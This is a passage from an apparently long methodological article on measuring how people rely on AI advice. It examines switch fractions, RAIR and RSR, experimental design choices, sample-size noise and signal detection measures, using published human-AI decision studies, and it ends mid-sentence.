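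The switch fraction captures appropriate reliance much better once researchers split it by whether the model was right. Raees and Papangelis class it as a measure of "mere" reliance and write that it does not capture whether reliance was appropriate, which is true of the pooled figure. But they also accept RAIR and RSR as measures of appropriate reliance, and in a yes/no task, which 14 of the 22 experiments included, these are the correct-switch rate and one minus the wrong-switch rate.

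Researchers can report the pooled switch fraction alongside measures split by whether the model was right. All seven experiments that the appendix lists under the switch fraction also reported either RAIR and RSR or over-reliance and under-reliance. This is partly because Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching from their review. Their sample therefore can't show how many researchers report only a pooled switch fraction.

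## Does a switch show that the advice changed the person's mind?

In the two-step design, a switch shows only that an answer changed after the advice appeared. The correct-switch and wrong-switch rates both count a switch as an effect of the advice, but people change answers for other reasons too. Advice can also influence people who keep their answer.

### Second thoughts

People sometimes revise an answer because someone asks the question again. They may notice a detail they missed, correct a misclick, or lean the other way after being undecided from the start. In a yes/no task, any such revision counts as a switch if the first answer disagreed with the advice, even if the person never looked at the advice.

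Researchers can measure how often people would switch without advice by having a control group answer each question twice on their own. They then calculate the group's switch fraction using the model's answers, which the group never saw. Suppose the control group moves to the model's answer in 12 out of 100 disagreements, and a group that sees the advice does so in 40 out of 100. The advice then accounts for about 28 of the 40 switches, and the other 12 would have happened anyway.

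This baseline should come only from cases where the person and the model disagree, because disagreements are probably more common on hard questions, where people are less sure and more likely to revise. The correct-switch and wrong-switch rates also need separate baselines. If a second look helps people find their own mistakes, they will revise wrong answers more often than right ones. In a yes/no task, that raises the correct-switch rate more than the wrong-switch rate, and the difference can look like an ability to tell right advice from wrong advice.

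*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) had no such control group, but its results indirectly indicate how common second thoughts are. Fifty people without medical training judged whether 15 skin images showed cancer, then received advice from a model that was right on 12 of them. Of their 750 initial answers, 375 agreed with the model and 375 disagreed. Participants switched in 200 of the disagreements but in only 6 of the agreements. If they had often changed answers for reasons unrelated to the advice, they should also have done so when the model agreed with them.

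However, 6 out of 375 is probably too low an estimate of how often people would switch without advice. Hearing that the model agrees gives people a reason to stop thinking about a case, and participants' confidence rose by an average of 14 points out of 100 when it agreed with them. People who answer twice without advice don't get this reassurance and may revise more. The low rate makes random clicking at the second step an unlikely explanation for most of the 200 switches, but it can't show how many participants would have reconsidered on their own.

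Participants moved away from the model much more often in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021), where workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk predicted whether offenders would be arrested again within three years. In the two-step group, participants changed 10.2% of their yes/no answers after seeing a statistical tool's risk estimate, but agreement with the tool rose only from 61.7% to 65.4%. The changes towards the tool and away from it add up to 10.2 points, and the rise in agreement means they differ by 3.7, so about 7.0% of answers moved towards the tool and 3.2% moved away. Dividing these by the initial rates of disagreement and agreement, respectively, gives the figures in the second column.

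| | Skin images | Re-arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Switched after a disagreement | 53% | about 18% |
| Left a shared answer | 1.6% | about 5% |

If people changed their answers for reasons unrelated to the advice equally often whether the advice agreed or disagreed with them, these changes would account for about 3% of the switches in the skin-cancer task but more than a quarter of those in the re-arrest task. Such changes can therefore make up a larger share of a low switch fraction than of a high one.

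But some of the movement away from the tool was probably a response to its advice. The tool showed only a probability, which the researchers counted as a prediction of re-arrest if it was 50% or higher. A participant who thought the risk was 20% and answered "no" might see an estimate of 45% and change to "yes". The researchers would count this as switching away from a prediction the participant had initially agreed with, even though the participant had moved towards the tool's estimate. Fogliato and colleagues think participants might not have made such switches if they had also seen a yes/no verdict.

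### Careless first answers

Someone who knows that advice is coming has less reason to work hard on the initial answer. They can guess, wait for the advice and only then think about the case.

An invented example shows how much this could distort the results. Suppose a participant gets 70% of yes/no cases right when they think about them, and the model gets 80% right, with errors unrelated to the participant's. The participant tosses a coin for the initial answer, then ignores the advice and works out the final answer alone. That answer will match the model's in 62% of cases:

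(0.70 × 0.80) + (0.30 × 0.20) = 0.62

The coin toss is unrelated to the case, so the same figure applies to the disagreements and the switch fraction is 0.62. The correct-switch rate is 0.70 and the wrong-switch rate is 0.30. From these figures, the participant appears to rely heavily on the model and to be fairly good at spotting its errors, although the model had no influence on their answers. If they had done the same thinking before giving their initial answer, they would never have switched.

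Payment can encourage this behaviour. The bonuses in Yin and colleagues' first experiment, for example, rewarded only final answers. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on AI-assisted decisions by online workers. Fifty-two of the papers mentioned bonuses, most of them for good performance, but only 12 discussed how payment might have affected the results. One scheme quoted in the review paid a dollar if the participant's final prediction was correct on a randomly chosen case, with no reward for a careful initial answer.

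In the re-arrest experiment, only the final answers counted towards the two-step group's bonus of up to $5. Fogliato and colleagues wanted participants to put equal effort into both answers, so they told them that their pay depended on accuracy but not that the initial answers were excluded. This works only if participants don't guess the rule. Paying for either the initial or the final answer, chosen at random afterwards, would encourage effort on both without hiding the payment rule.

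It is unclear how much difference payment makes. Kaur and colleagues cite one study in which rewards affected over-reliance, while Yin and colleagues detected no effect from the bonuses they offered.

Researchers can also require a minimum time before an answer, but this is a weak safeguard. Participants in the re-arrest experiment typically took about ten seconds to read an offender's description and make two predictions. Correct predictions took no longer on average than wrong ones, so response time is a poor indicator of how carefully people answered, except perhaps for the fastest participants. A maximum time limit could make the problem worse by pushing people to guess.

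Attention checks were better at catching carelessness. Some descriptions stated whether the offender had been rearrested, so anyone who read the text would know the answer. About 900 of the 1,438 people who tried the survey failed one of these checks and could not continue. Without the checks, many of them would presumably have stayed in the data.

A person's first answer can also be just the form's default. In the radiology experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, the form initially marked every finding "no". The two-step group revised only 70 of 10,560 findings after seeing the AI's output, and in 47 of these a radiologist added a finding that the AI had flagged. In some of those 47 cases, the radiologist may never have considered the finding before seeing the AI's output, so the initial "no" was not a judgement that the AI changed. A form with no default answer would avoid this uncertainty.

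### Does answering first change how people use advice?

Committing to an initial answer, even a careful one, may change how a person treats the advice, which can affect the result. Designers have used this effect to reduce over-reliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely examine each AI suggestion and instead follow a general rule about whether the AI is any good. They tested three designs meant to interrupt this habit. One made participants decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, another showed the suggestion only on request, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it.

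The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They were asked to remove the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of cases. The researchers compared the three designs with two simpler ones that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. When the AI was wrong, participants chose as follows.

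| | Shown immediately | Three designs combined |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the ingredient that the AI wrongly suggested | 64% | 48% |
| Removed the right ingredient | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion on both choices | 30% | 26% |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but the third was not. Participants without AI removed the right ingredient in 49% of the same cases, so when the AI was wrong, people did far worse with its advice than without it, even in the designs meant to make them think. Across all cases, including those where the AI was right, accuracy was about the same with the three designs as with the simpler ones.

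The figures are only weak evidence about answering first, because they combine it with the other two designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three, but that does not show that each would have worked alone. If answering first does reduce over-reliance, a two-step experiment, which has people answer first, should find less over-reliance than one that shows them the advice immediately.

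Fogliato's two experiments, run with different colleagues, compared the one-step and two-step designs directly. The re-arrest experiment had 260 participants in the one-step group and 271 in the two-step group. The radiology experiment had 11 and 8, respectively.

| | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Re-arrest** | | |
| Final answers correct | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Final answers matching the tool | 65.4% | 65.4% |
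| Average distance from the tool's risk estimate | 16.1 points | 13.3 points |
| **X-rays** | | |
| Final answers correct | 91% | 90% |
| Final answers matching the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Findings marked present when the AI flagged them | 71% | 65% |

In the re-arrest experiment, answering first made no detectable difference to accuracy or to how often yes/no answers matched the tool's. But the two-step group, which answered first, ended up with risk estimates closer to the tool's than the one-step group did. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought the one-step group would anchor on the tool's estimate. The two-step group also reported revising 59% of its risk estimates because of the tool, compared with 36% in the one-step group. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that writing down an initial estimate may have made people more aware of the tool's influence.

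The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice (the two-step group) agreed with it less, mainly on findings that did not threaten the animal's health. When the AI flagged one of these, the one-step group marked it as present 76% of the time and the two-step group 65%. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The researchers also separately analyzed the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least, where the correct answer was most certain. On these, the one-step group was more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%), and the two-step group was more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%).

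Most findings were absent and easy to agree on, so a difference of two points in overall agreement can reflect a much larger difference in how often the AI changed an answer. The two-step radiologists revised their answer in only about 5% of disagreements. Their initial answers can also serve as the unadvised control group that the method in *Beyond AI advice* needs. Those answers matched the AI about 88.4% of the time, which left 11.6% of findings on which the AI could have changed the answer. The one-step group's agreement of 91% was 2.6 points higher, and dividing 2.6 by 11.6 gives an acceptance rate of about 0.22, which would be roughly four times the two-step group's rate. This estimate is rough because the groups were tiny and rounding alone allows anything from about 0.14 to 0.30. But it suggests that the switch fraction could greatly understate how much an AI influences people who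 see its output from the start.

The same calculation for the re-arrest experiment gives an acceptance rate of about 0.10 in both groups. This is lower than the two-step group's switch fraction of 0.18 because the group method takes moves towards the tool and subtracts moves away from it.

The experiments may have had different results because the radiologists were experts doing familiar work, while the re-arrest participants were laypeople predicting something they probably had little experience of. Another possible reason is that the AI marked X-ray findings with a red triangle, a more definite signal than a percentage. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists in the two-step group disregarded the advice partly because using it meant reopening work they had just finished. Radiologists in that group found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the one-step group, but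 with so few radiologists this difference could be due to chance. Both papers cite an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people who answered first made slightly better predictions. The evidence does not show that answering first reliably makes people more or less accurate.

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) prefer the one-step design. They point out that many real decisions have no stage at which a person decides alone. A loan officer, for instance, may open an application and find the AI's recommendation already attached.

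In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define a person's level of reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. This is the switch fraction expressed as a probability. The definition doesn't cover cases where the two recommendations agree, so their method requires knowing what the person would have recommended without the AI.

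The two positions are compatible, because one is about whether an experiment resembles real work and the other about what it can measure. The loan officer's final decisions show how many of the AI's errors reach customers, but not how many of those errors the officer would have made alone. Methods that need no initial answer, such as comparing groups, can only partly provide this information. Researchers who want to apply a switch fraction to a one-step workplace can at least run a one-step group alongside the two-step one. If the two groups' final answers are similar, as they were for re-arrest, the fraction is more likely to apply to the workplace.

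Another option is to separate the two answers in time. In an example Guo and colleagues use to explain their method, participants answer all 20 cases alone, then answer them again with the AI's advice. They may feel less attached to an answer they gave 20 cases ago than to one they have just entered. But they may also forget their reasons for it and judge the case afresh, which would lead to more switches that the advice didn't cause and make a control group without advice more important.

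### Influence without a switch

Advice can affect people even when their answers stay the same, for example by confirming a mistake. In the skin-cancer experiment, the AI was wrong in 150 cases, and participants ended up with its wrong answer in 109 of them. Only 46 of these were switches. In the other 63, participants had already made the same mistake and kept their answer after the AI agreed.

The AI did not cause those initial mistakes, but it may have discouraged participants from correcting them. When the AI gave the same wrong answer, participants changed theirs in only one of 64 cases. A control group that answered twice without advice would show how many of these mistakes people normally correct. If that group corrected ten of 64 such mistakes, for example, the AI's agreement would have prevented nine corrections, none of which would appear in the switch fraction.

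Agreement also made some participants more certain of their mistakes. Cao and colleagues examined cases where the AI had agreed with a participant whose final answer was wrong. In nearly all of them, the AI was wrong too. Confidence rose by 13 points among participants who saw only the AI's answer, and by 10 points among those who also saw the AI's confidence as a percentage. It fell by 2.5 points in a third group, who saw a description of how often the AI would be right in 100 similar cases. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 68 such cases across four groups, but the first and third groups differed significantly. Recording only switches would not have revealed this benefit of the third format.

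A mistaken person who has become more confident may be less likely to seek a second opinion or notice later evidence against their view. Because confident people usually switch less, advice on early questions could also change how people respond to later disagreements with the AI. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people's self-confidence rose more during a task if they received advice from a generative AI. Those who relied more on the advice also tended to gain more confidence, both in themselves and in the AI.

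Advice can also shift a belief without changing the choice that depends on it. Suppose someone thinks an offender has an 80% chance of being rearrested, and a tool estimates 40%. The person lowers their estimate to 65% but still predicts rearrest. They have moved 15 of the 40 percentage points towards the tool's estimate, but the switch fraction counts this as no reliance.

Participants in the re-arrest experiment behaved much like this on average. They moved their risk estimates 37% of the way towards the tool's, leaving out cases where the two were already within five points. But they changed only about one in ten of their yes/no answers, and not always in the tool's direction. The tool's influence therefore looks considerable if measured by the estimates alone, but small if measured by the answers alone.

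Participants' answers also didn't always follow from their estimates. To earn the largest bonus, they should have predicted re-arrest whenever they thought it more likely than not, but only about a third consistently answered "yes" above 50% and "no" below it. When participants put the risk below 50%, they still predicted re-arrest about a quarter of the time, and most had no fixed threshold of their own. So researchers can't reliably infer a change in someone's answer from a change in their estimate, or vice versa.

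*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) uses an activation-integration model, which splits advice-taking into two stages: whether a person responds to the advice at all, and how far they then move towards it. A yes/no switch measure combines the two, so someone who ignores the advice and someone who takes it seriously but ends up just short of changing their answer both count as not switching.

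The consequences of being wrong can also affect how far a belief must move before the answer changes. In the skin-cancer experiment, 59% of initial answers were "cancer", although only three of the 15 images showed it, and Cao and colleagues suspect that participants were afraid of missing a case. After allowing for confidence and other factors, the odds of switching were 60% lower for participants who first answered "cancer" than for those who first answered "benign". Some of those who kept "cancer" may have found the AI's reassurance fairly convincing, but not enough to risk leaving a tumour untreated.

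## Can switch fractions be compared across people, tasks and models?

Even if advice caused every switch, two switch fractions might not be comparable, because each participant's initial answers determine which cases enter the denominator. Two people can work through the same list with the same model and be scored on largely different cases.

### Different people, different disagreements

Suppose that experts and beginners each have 40 disagreements with the model, and that both groups switch in 80% of those on hard cases and 20% of those on easy cases. Experts and the model both get most easy cases right, so they disagree mainly on hard ones. Beginners also make mistakes on easy cases, so they disagree with the model on those too.

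| | Experts | Beginners |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements on hard cases | 30 | 10 |
| Disagreements on easy cases | 10 | 30 |
| Switches on hard cases | 24 | 8 |
| Switches on easy cases | 2 | 6 |
| Switch fraction | 26/40 = 0.65 | 14/40 = 0.35 |

The experts seem almost twice as ready to switch, although an expert and a beginner who disagreed with the model on the same case would be equally likely to switch.

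Splitting the switch fraction by whether the model was right doesn't make it comparable across people. In a yes/no task, the correct-switch rate covers the cases a person first got wrong, and experts and beginners get different cases wrong.

### Different models, different disagreements

The pooled switch fraction also depends on the model's accuracy. For example, suppose a person is right in 70% of yes/no cases and has a correct-switch rate of 0.60 and a wrong-switch rate of 0.30. The person makes 1,000 decisions with each of two models, whose errors are unrelated to the person's own.

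| | Model right in 90% of cases | Model right in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the model was right | 270 | 180 |
| Disagreements in which the model was wrong | 70 | 280 |
| Switches | 183 | 192 |
| Switch fraction | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The person accepts right advice at the same rate whichever model gives it, and the same is true of wrong advice. The switch fraction is lower with the weaker model because more of the advice that contradicts the person's initial answer is wrong, and the person is less likely to accept wrong advice.

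Something similar happened in ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions and then consulted one of two older language models, GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* reanalysed 2,199 of these answers. Workers' accuracy rose by 8.1 percentage points more with GPT-4o than with Llama. The paper sorted the cases by whether the worker's initial answer was right and whether the model was right. If workers had handled each kind of case the same way with both models, the different mix of cases would still have produced about 93% of the 8.1 points, with a plausible range of 68% to 148%. A direct test also detected no difference in how workers treated the two models.

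### How experimenters choose the cases

If people and the model were both nearly always right, they would rarely disagree and the model would give little wrong advice. Researchers therefore tend to pick hard cases and fix the model's accuracy. In a one-step experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants attempted ten difficult visual puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on six. People without AI solved only 24.6% of them. A second one-step experiment, with logic questions from a law-school admission test, also fixed the AI's accuracy at 60%. Researchers choose cases for two-step experiments in much the same way. Casolin and colleagues set their AI's accuracy at 58% to match people's accuracy in pilot tests.

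Two models can be equally accurate but differ in how convincing their errors are. In the puzzle experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet advised the group that saw written explanations, while a specialised puzzle-solving model called DCNet advised the group that saw heatmaps. Each model was right on six puzzles out of ten, but one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot than the other's.

The choice of cases can also determine how unsure people are. Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, asked 112 people to predict whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year. Their model was right 82% of the time on test data, but they selected cases on which it was right 75% of the time, to bring its accuracy closer to that of laypeople. They also chose half the cases because people tended to be unsure about them, and left out all cases where the model's confidence was between 65% and 80%. The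 same participants might have switched much more or less often on a random sample of cases.

The way cases are selected can even remove a clue that would be useful in practice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an AI judged whether used cars were overpriced. Besides the overall verdict, some participants saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the technical details. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not these two verdicts agreed. Showing the separate verdicts increased how often participants followed right advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but reduced how often they rejected wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. The design isolates the persuasive effect of visible agreement, so it can't show how people would do where agreement is a sign that the AI is right.

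### Counting switches over all cases

Dividing switches by all cases instead of disagreements would give everyone the same denominator. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* does this for yes/no decisions and derives the switching rate from a model of how people combine evidence. In this model, the person and the AI each have evidence for "yes" or "no". The person adds the two together, after multiplying the AI's evidence by a trust weight. The earlier formula for the share of decisions that change then becomes

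switching rate = Φ(*h*) + Φ(*r*) − 2Φ₂(*h*, *r*; *ρ*)

The terms are again accuracy alone, accuracy with advice and the probability of being right both times. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ₂ is its two-variable version. The correlation *ρ* describes how closely the person's combined evidence follows the evidence they started with. For someone who treats the AI's evidence as independent of their own,

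*h* = √(*H* ÷ 2)

*r* = (*H* + *tA*) ÷ √(2(*H* + *t*(*t* + 2*v*)*A*))

*ρ* = (*H* + *tvA*) ÷ √(*H*(*H* + *t*(*t* + 2*v*)*A*))

*H* and *A* are the strengths of the person's and the AI's evidence, and *t* is the trust weight. The overlap, *v*, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. When overlap is high, the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

The table applies the formula to an AI that is right 80% of the time. A trust weight of 1 means the person doesn't discount the AI's evidence. The first three rows use a weight of 0.25, which is close to the study's estimate of 0.285 for the ChatBench workers. In this model, people never change an answer that matches the AI's, so the switch fraction is the switching rate divided by the share of disagreements.

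| Person's accuracy alone | Overlap | Trust weight | Disagreements, share of all cases | Switches, share of all cases | Switch fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0.25 | 38% | 12% | 0.32 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.25 | 25% | 8% | 0.32 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.25 | 32% | 6% | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0 | 1 | 38% | 26% | 0.69 |

When overlap increases, the person and the AI disagree less often, so the switching rate falls by a third while the switch fraction hardly changes. This makes switching rates hard to compare when overlap differs. Both figures rise with trust but fall as the person becomes more skilled, so a low figure could mean distrust or competence. Measuring trust with this model therefore requires more than a switching rate. Even though the study compared the same pool of workers across two AIs, its two estimates of how well workers allowed for overlap were 0.3 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

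Published definitions don't always make the denominator clear. Raees and Papangelis describe the switch fraction as the percentage of decisions that people change after seeing the advice, and *More Isn't Always Better* calls it a proportion of "cases". The figures in *More Isn't Always Better* must be shares of disagreements, because if they were shares of all cases, participants would have started out disagreeing with some unanimous panels at least 84% of the time. Bhattacharya and colleagues report their rates as shares of all guesses.

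### How few answers lie behind a score

Someone who completes 40 tasks might disagree with the model in 10, of which perhaps 4 involve wrong advice. If they switch in two of those four, their wrong-switch rate is 0.50, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of

√(0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 4) = 0.25

A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.93, so the person could nearly always resist wrong advice or nearly always accept it. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 100 disagreements with wrong advice, or about 1,000 tasks.

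When each person's switch fraction is based on only a few answers, chance can make people look more different than they are. In a study by He and colleagues, participants received only two pieces of wrong advice per batch and were grouped by whether they underestimated, correctly estimated or overestimated their own scores. Average RSR in the three groups was 0.67, 0.41 and 0.27, with standard deviations between 0.43 and 0.47. If everyone within a group had the same tendency to keep a right answer, chance alone would produce standard deviations of 0.44 to 0.49 with one usable answer per person, or 0.31 to 0.35 with two. Much of the variation within the groups could therefore be noise.

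Averaging over many people helps, but comparisons between groups can still have too little data. Papantonis and Belle found that restricting their analysis to disagreements "greatly reduced" its statistical power. Participants switched in 50% of disagreements when they saw only the model's prediction, 37% when they also saw its confidence, 45% when they saw its error rates as well, and 34% when the researchers added explanations. None of their tests on switching found a significant difference.

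They describe some finer patterns anyway. When participants were unsure and the model confidently predicted a lower salary, 60% of those who saw only its confidence switched, compared with 89% of those who also knew that such predictions were right 91% of the time. This is a plausible response to useful information, but each group had only about 28 people with 16 decisions each, and the researchers divided the disagreements by the participant's confidence, the model's confidence and the predicted salary. If people's errors were unrelated to the model's, each percentage would be based on only about 20 disagreements.

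### Missing scores and averages

Some participants have no correct-switch rate or no wrong-switch rate because they had no disagreements of the relevant kind. Leaving them out changes the sample. In a yes/no task, people without a wrong-switch rate also got wrong every case the model got wrong, so the remaining participants will tend to be more skilled.

Casolin and colleagues instead give a score of 50% to participants whose RAIR or RSR is undefined because they agreed with the AI on every trial. They argue that this value represents neither appropriate nor inappropriate reliance, but it still affects the average. If 90 people average an RSR of 0.80 and another 10 are given 0.50, the overall average drops to 0.77, even though there is no evidence about how those ten would respond to a disagreement.

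*Beyond AI advice* has a similar problem when it estimates acceptance by comparing groups with and without advice. If everyone in the control group already agrees with the AI on a case, the study sets that case's acceptance rate to zero. It therefore scores an easy case, where people would agree with the AI anyway, as if everyone had rejected the advice.

Researchers can also combine the scores that do exist in two ways. They can pool everyone's disagreements and calculate one ratio, or calculate a ratio for each person and average them. Casolin and colleagues illustrate the difference with two participants. Participant A starts with one wrong answer and keeps it, while participant B starts with one wrong answer and corrects it, so both methods give a RAIR of 0.50. If B starts with two wrong answers and corrects both, the average is still 0.50, but the pooled RAIR is 0.67.

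Casolin and colleagues prefer averaging because pooling gives more weight to participants with more initial mistakes. They write that less accurate participants push the pooled RAIR up, but this happens only if those participants also switch more than others. But averaging gives a score based on one disagreement as much weight as a score based on ten. The pooled figure is more useful to an employer who wants to know how many disagreements will end in a switch. The average better describes a typical person, if each person has enough disagreements.

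### Making comparisons fairer

The simplest precaution is to assign people to groups at random and give every group the same cases and predictions, as Yin and colleagues did. The groups should then disagree with the model on similar cases at first, but this can change if a tutorial or feedback improves one group's initial answers. Giving experts and beginners the same cases doesn't make their switch fractions comparable, because they will still disagree with the model on different ones.

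Researchers can also compare switch fractions separately on hard and easy cases, then weight the results to a common mix of the two. With equal weights, the experts and beginners in the first example would both score 0.50. This method requires a good measure of difficulty and enough disagreements at each level, and the experts' rate on easy cases came from only ten disagreements.

A statistical model can make a similar adjustment without sorting cases into categories. It estimates the odds of a switch from the person, the case and the experimental condition, so a high switch rate on a hard case is attributed partly to the case. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* included effects for participants and tasks. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), which tested an AI that sometimes abstains, adjusted for differences between questions and for participants'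 initial correctness, confidence and response times. The effect of abstention on acceptance of advice was about 19 percentage points more favourable among "perceived expert" users than among non-experts. Without the adjustment for questions, part of such a gap could have arisen because the two groups disagreed with the AI on different questions.

How much cases matter seems to vary between experiments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the estimated variation in final accuracy was large between cars and almost zero between people. The estimates imply that a typical participant would be right about 80% of the time on a fairly easy car and 40% on a fairly hard one, partly because the AI's advice was wrong on some cars. *The explanation makes sense* found the reverse for switching, with some variation between people and none between news articles. The lack of variation between articles is weak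 evidence, because the study had 372 decisions on 60 articles, or about six per article, and participants changed fewer than 60 of those decisions. That is too few switches for a model to reliably separate differences between people from differences between articles.

Another approach is to compare people who were equally confident in their initial answers. In the first experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each additional point on a five-point confidence scale reduced the odds of adopting conflicting advice by about 42%. At that rate, someone who switches half the time at a confidence of 3 would switch about 37% of the time at 4 and 25% at 5. A group that is one point more confident could therefore look less willing to rely on AI than another group with the same opinion of it.

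People may use confidence scales differently, and a "4" from a cautious person may express more certainty than a "4" from someone else. Adjusting for confidence can also hide a real effect. If a tutorial makes people switch more by showing them that they know less than they thought, comparing people at equal confidence removes the change that the tutorial produced.

### Would the same person get the same score again?

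If the switch fraction describes a lasting tendency, people who score high on one set of cases should also score high on another. Researchers seem to have paid little attention to whether they do.

Chance alone limits how repeatable the scores can be. Suppose people's true wrong-switch rates average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.20. With four relevant disagreements per person, the correlation between scores on two similar sets of cases would be only about 0.43, even if nobody's tendency changed. With ten disagreements it would be about 0.66.

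He and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Their participants answered two batches of questions, and some received a tutorial in between that showed them their mistakes. The table shows the average scores of those who had misjudged their own performance in the first batch.

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| **Had underestimated themselves** | | |
| Switch fraction | 0.47 | 0.48 |
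| RSR | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| **Had overestimated themselves** | | |
| Switch fraction | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| RSR | 0.29 | 0.52 |

The difference in switching mostly persisted, but the difference in RSR reversed. He and colleagues conclude that the tutorial helped people who had overestimated themselves and harmed those who had underestimated themselves. Luck may explain part of both changes. People were more likely to be classed as underestimating themselves if they had scored unusually well in the first batch, and unusually good scores tend to fall the next time, with or without a tutorial. RSR is especially vulnerable to this because it is calculated from so few answers.

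These group averages suggest that readiness to switch is more stable than RSR, but they don't show whether individuals kept the same rank from one batch to the next. He and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check this by correlating scores between batches for the other 125 participants, who answered both without the tutorial.

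## Do higher scores mean better judgement or more switching?

Suppose a hospital adds explanations to a diagnostic AI, and the doctors' correct-switch rate rises from 0.60 to 0.80. The explanations may have helped the doctors recognise correct advice, or they may have made the AI more persuasive, so that doctors switch more often whatever it recommends. In the second case, the wrong-switch rate will rise too. Someone who always switches has a perfect correct-switch rate, and so a perfect RAIR, while someone who never switches has a perfect RSR.

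The result is easy to interpret if only the correct-switch rate rises, but harder if the wrong-switch rate rises too. Suppose the doctors' correct-switch rate goes from 0.60 to 0.80 and their wrong-switch rate goes from 0.40 to 0.63. The gap between the two rates narrows from 0.20 to 0.17, which looks like slightly worse judgement, but the doctors may be exactly as good at telling right advice from wrong as they were before.

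### Hits and false alarms

Signal detection theory describes how people decide whether something is there when the evidence is unclear, such as a doctor listening for a faint heart murmur. The number of murmurs the doctor reports depends on their hearing and on how readily they say "yes". A doctor who says "yes" for every patient catches every murmur (hits) but also reports murmurs in healthy hearts (false alarms). The theory uses the rates of hits and false alarms to separate the doctor's hearing from their readiness to say "yes".

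Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied signal detection theory to people who have to detect an AI's inaccurate or unfair outputs. *Beyond AI advice* extends their work to disagreements. Right advice is the signal, so the correct-switch rate is the hit rate and the wrong-switch rate is the false-alarm rate.

The theory assumes that when the AI contradicts someone, they form an impression of how convincing its answer is. The impressions from right and wrong advice follow overlapping bell curves of the same width, with right advice more convincing on average. The person switches when the impression exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Bias, written *c*, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those centres.

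Both can be calculated from the two switch rates. The function *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1.

*d′* = *z*(correct-switch rate) − *z*(wrong-switch rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(correct-switch rate) + *z*(wrong-switch rate)]

A sensitivity of 0 means the person switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong. A positive bias means the person is reluctant to switch, and a negative bias means they are ready to.

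| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-switch rate | 0.60 (*z* = 0.25) | 0.80 (*z* = 0.84) |
| Wrong-switch rate | 0.40 (*z* = −0.25) | 0.63 (*z* = 0.33) |
| Sensitivity | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Bias | 0.00 | −0.59 |

The doctors in the example have a lower threshold for switching, but they judge advice just as well as before. The gap between their correct-switch and wrong-switch rates narrowed only because the same sensitivity produces a smaller gap as both rates approach 1. At that sensitivity, a correct-switch rate of 0.95 would go with a wrong-switch rate of about 0.87.

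### Where the formulas can mislead

Someone can show high sensitivity without examining the advice. When a person and the model disagree on a yes/no question, the model is right whenever the person's initial answer is wrong. Someone who switches whenever they feel unsure, without looking at the model's reasons, will therefore show good sensitivity if their doubts are well founded.

The assumption of equally wide curves can also fail. Suppose the standard deviation of how convincing advice seems is 1 unit for wrong advice and 1.5 units for right advice, and right advice seems 1 unit more convincing on average. With a threshold half a unit above the average for wrong advice, the formula gives a sensitivity of 0.83. If the threshold drops by 1 unit, the formula gives 0.50, although the person's ability hasn't changed. Researchers can check for this by collecting confidence ratings, which show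 how the two rates change together across several thresholds.

Some researchers use measures that don't assume bell curves. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025), a paper on recommender systems, uses one called *A′*. For the doctors, *A′* is about 0.67 both before and after the explanations, so it leads to the same conclusion as *d′*.

Averaging rates over people can understate their sensitivity. Suppose two people both have a sensitivity of 1, but one is very reluctant to switch (rates of 0.31 and 0.07) and the other is very ready to (0.93 and 0.69). Their average rates are 0.62 and 0.38, which give a sensitivity of only 0.62. Calculating sensitivity for each person avoids this, but each person has only a small number of disagreements, so some may never switch to wrong advice. Their rate is then 0, which makes *z* infinite.

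A common remedy appears in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can spot AI teammates. For switching, it would be

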